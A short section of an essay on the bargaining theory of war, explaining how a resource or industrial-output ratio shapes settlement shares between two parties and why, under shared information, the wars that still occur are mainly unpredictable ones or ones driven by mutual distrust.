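### Resources as bargaining weight

If A and B settle, the resource ratio can still affect what each receives. When the costs of war are equal, the middle of the settlement range equals A's chance of winning. With m = 2, a settlement there gives A 50 per cent of the prize if the two have equal output, 80 per cent if A has twice B's output and 90 per cent if it has three times as much. A could therefore gain as much by building factories as by fighting, without losing any machines, though it might still need an army to make its position credible. Coe and Vaynman point out that states could in principle negotiate the same results without the cost of arming, but arms control has been very rare.

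This would also change which wars take place, because opponents can take anything they both know into account when they negotiate. *War Is in the Error Term* compares this to a poker game in which each player is dealt the same hand every round. Once the players knew one another's hands, they would have little reason to bet. If A and B can both measure each other's industrial output, a ratio of 3 to 1 is like a card everyone can see.

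Most of the wars that did occur would therefore be ones whose outcome was hard to forecast, and output would not reliably predict the winner. In the example of the final offer, war breaks out only if B has the secret weapon, and A then wins half the time rather than nine times in ten. The exceptions would be wars that began because neither side could trust the other, which two planners might be unable to avoid even if both forecast the result correctly.
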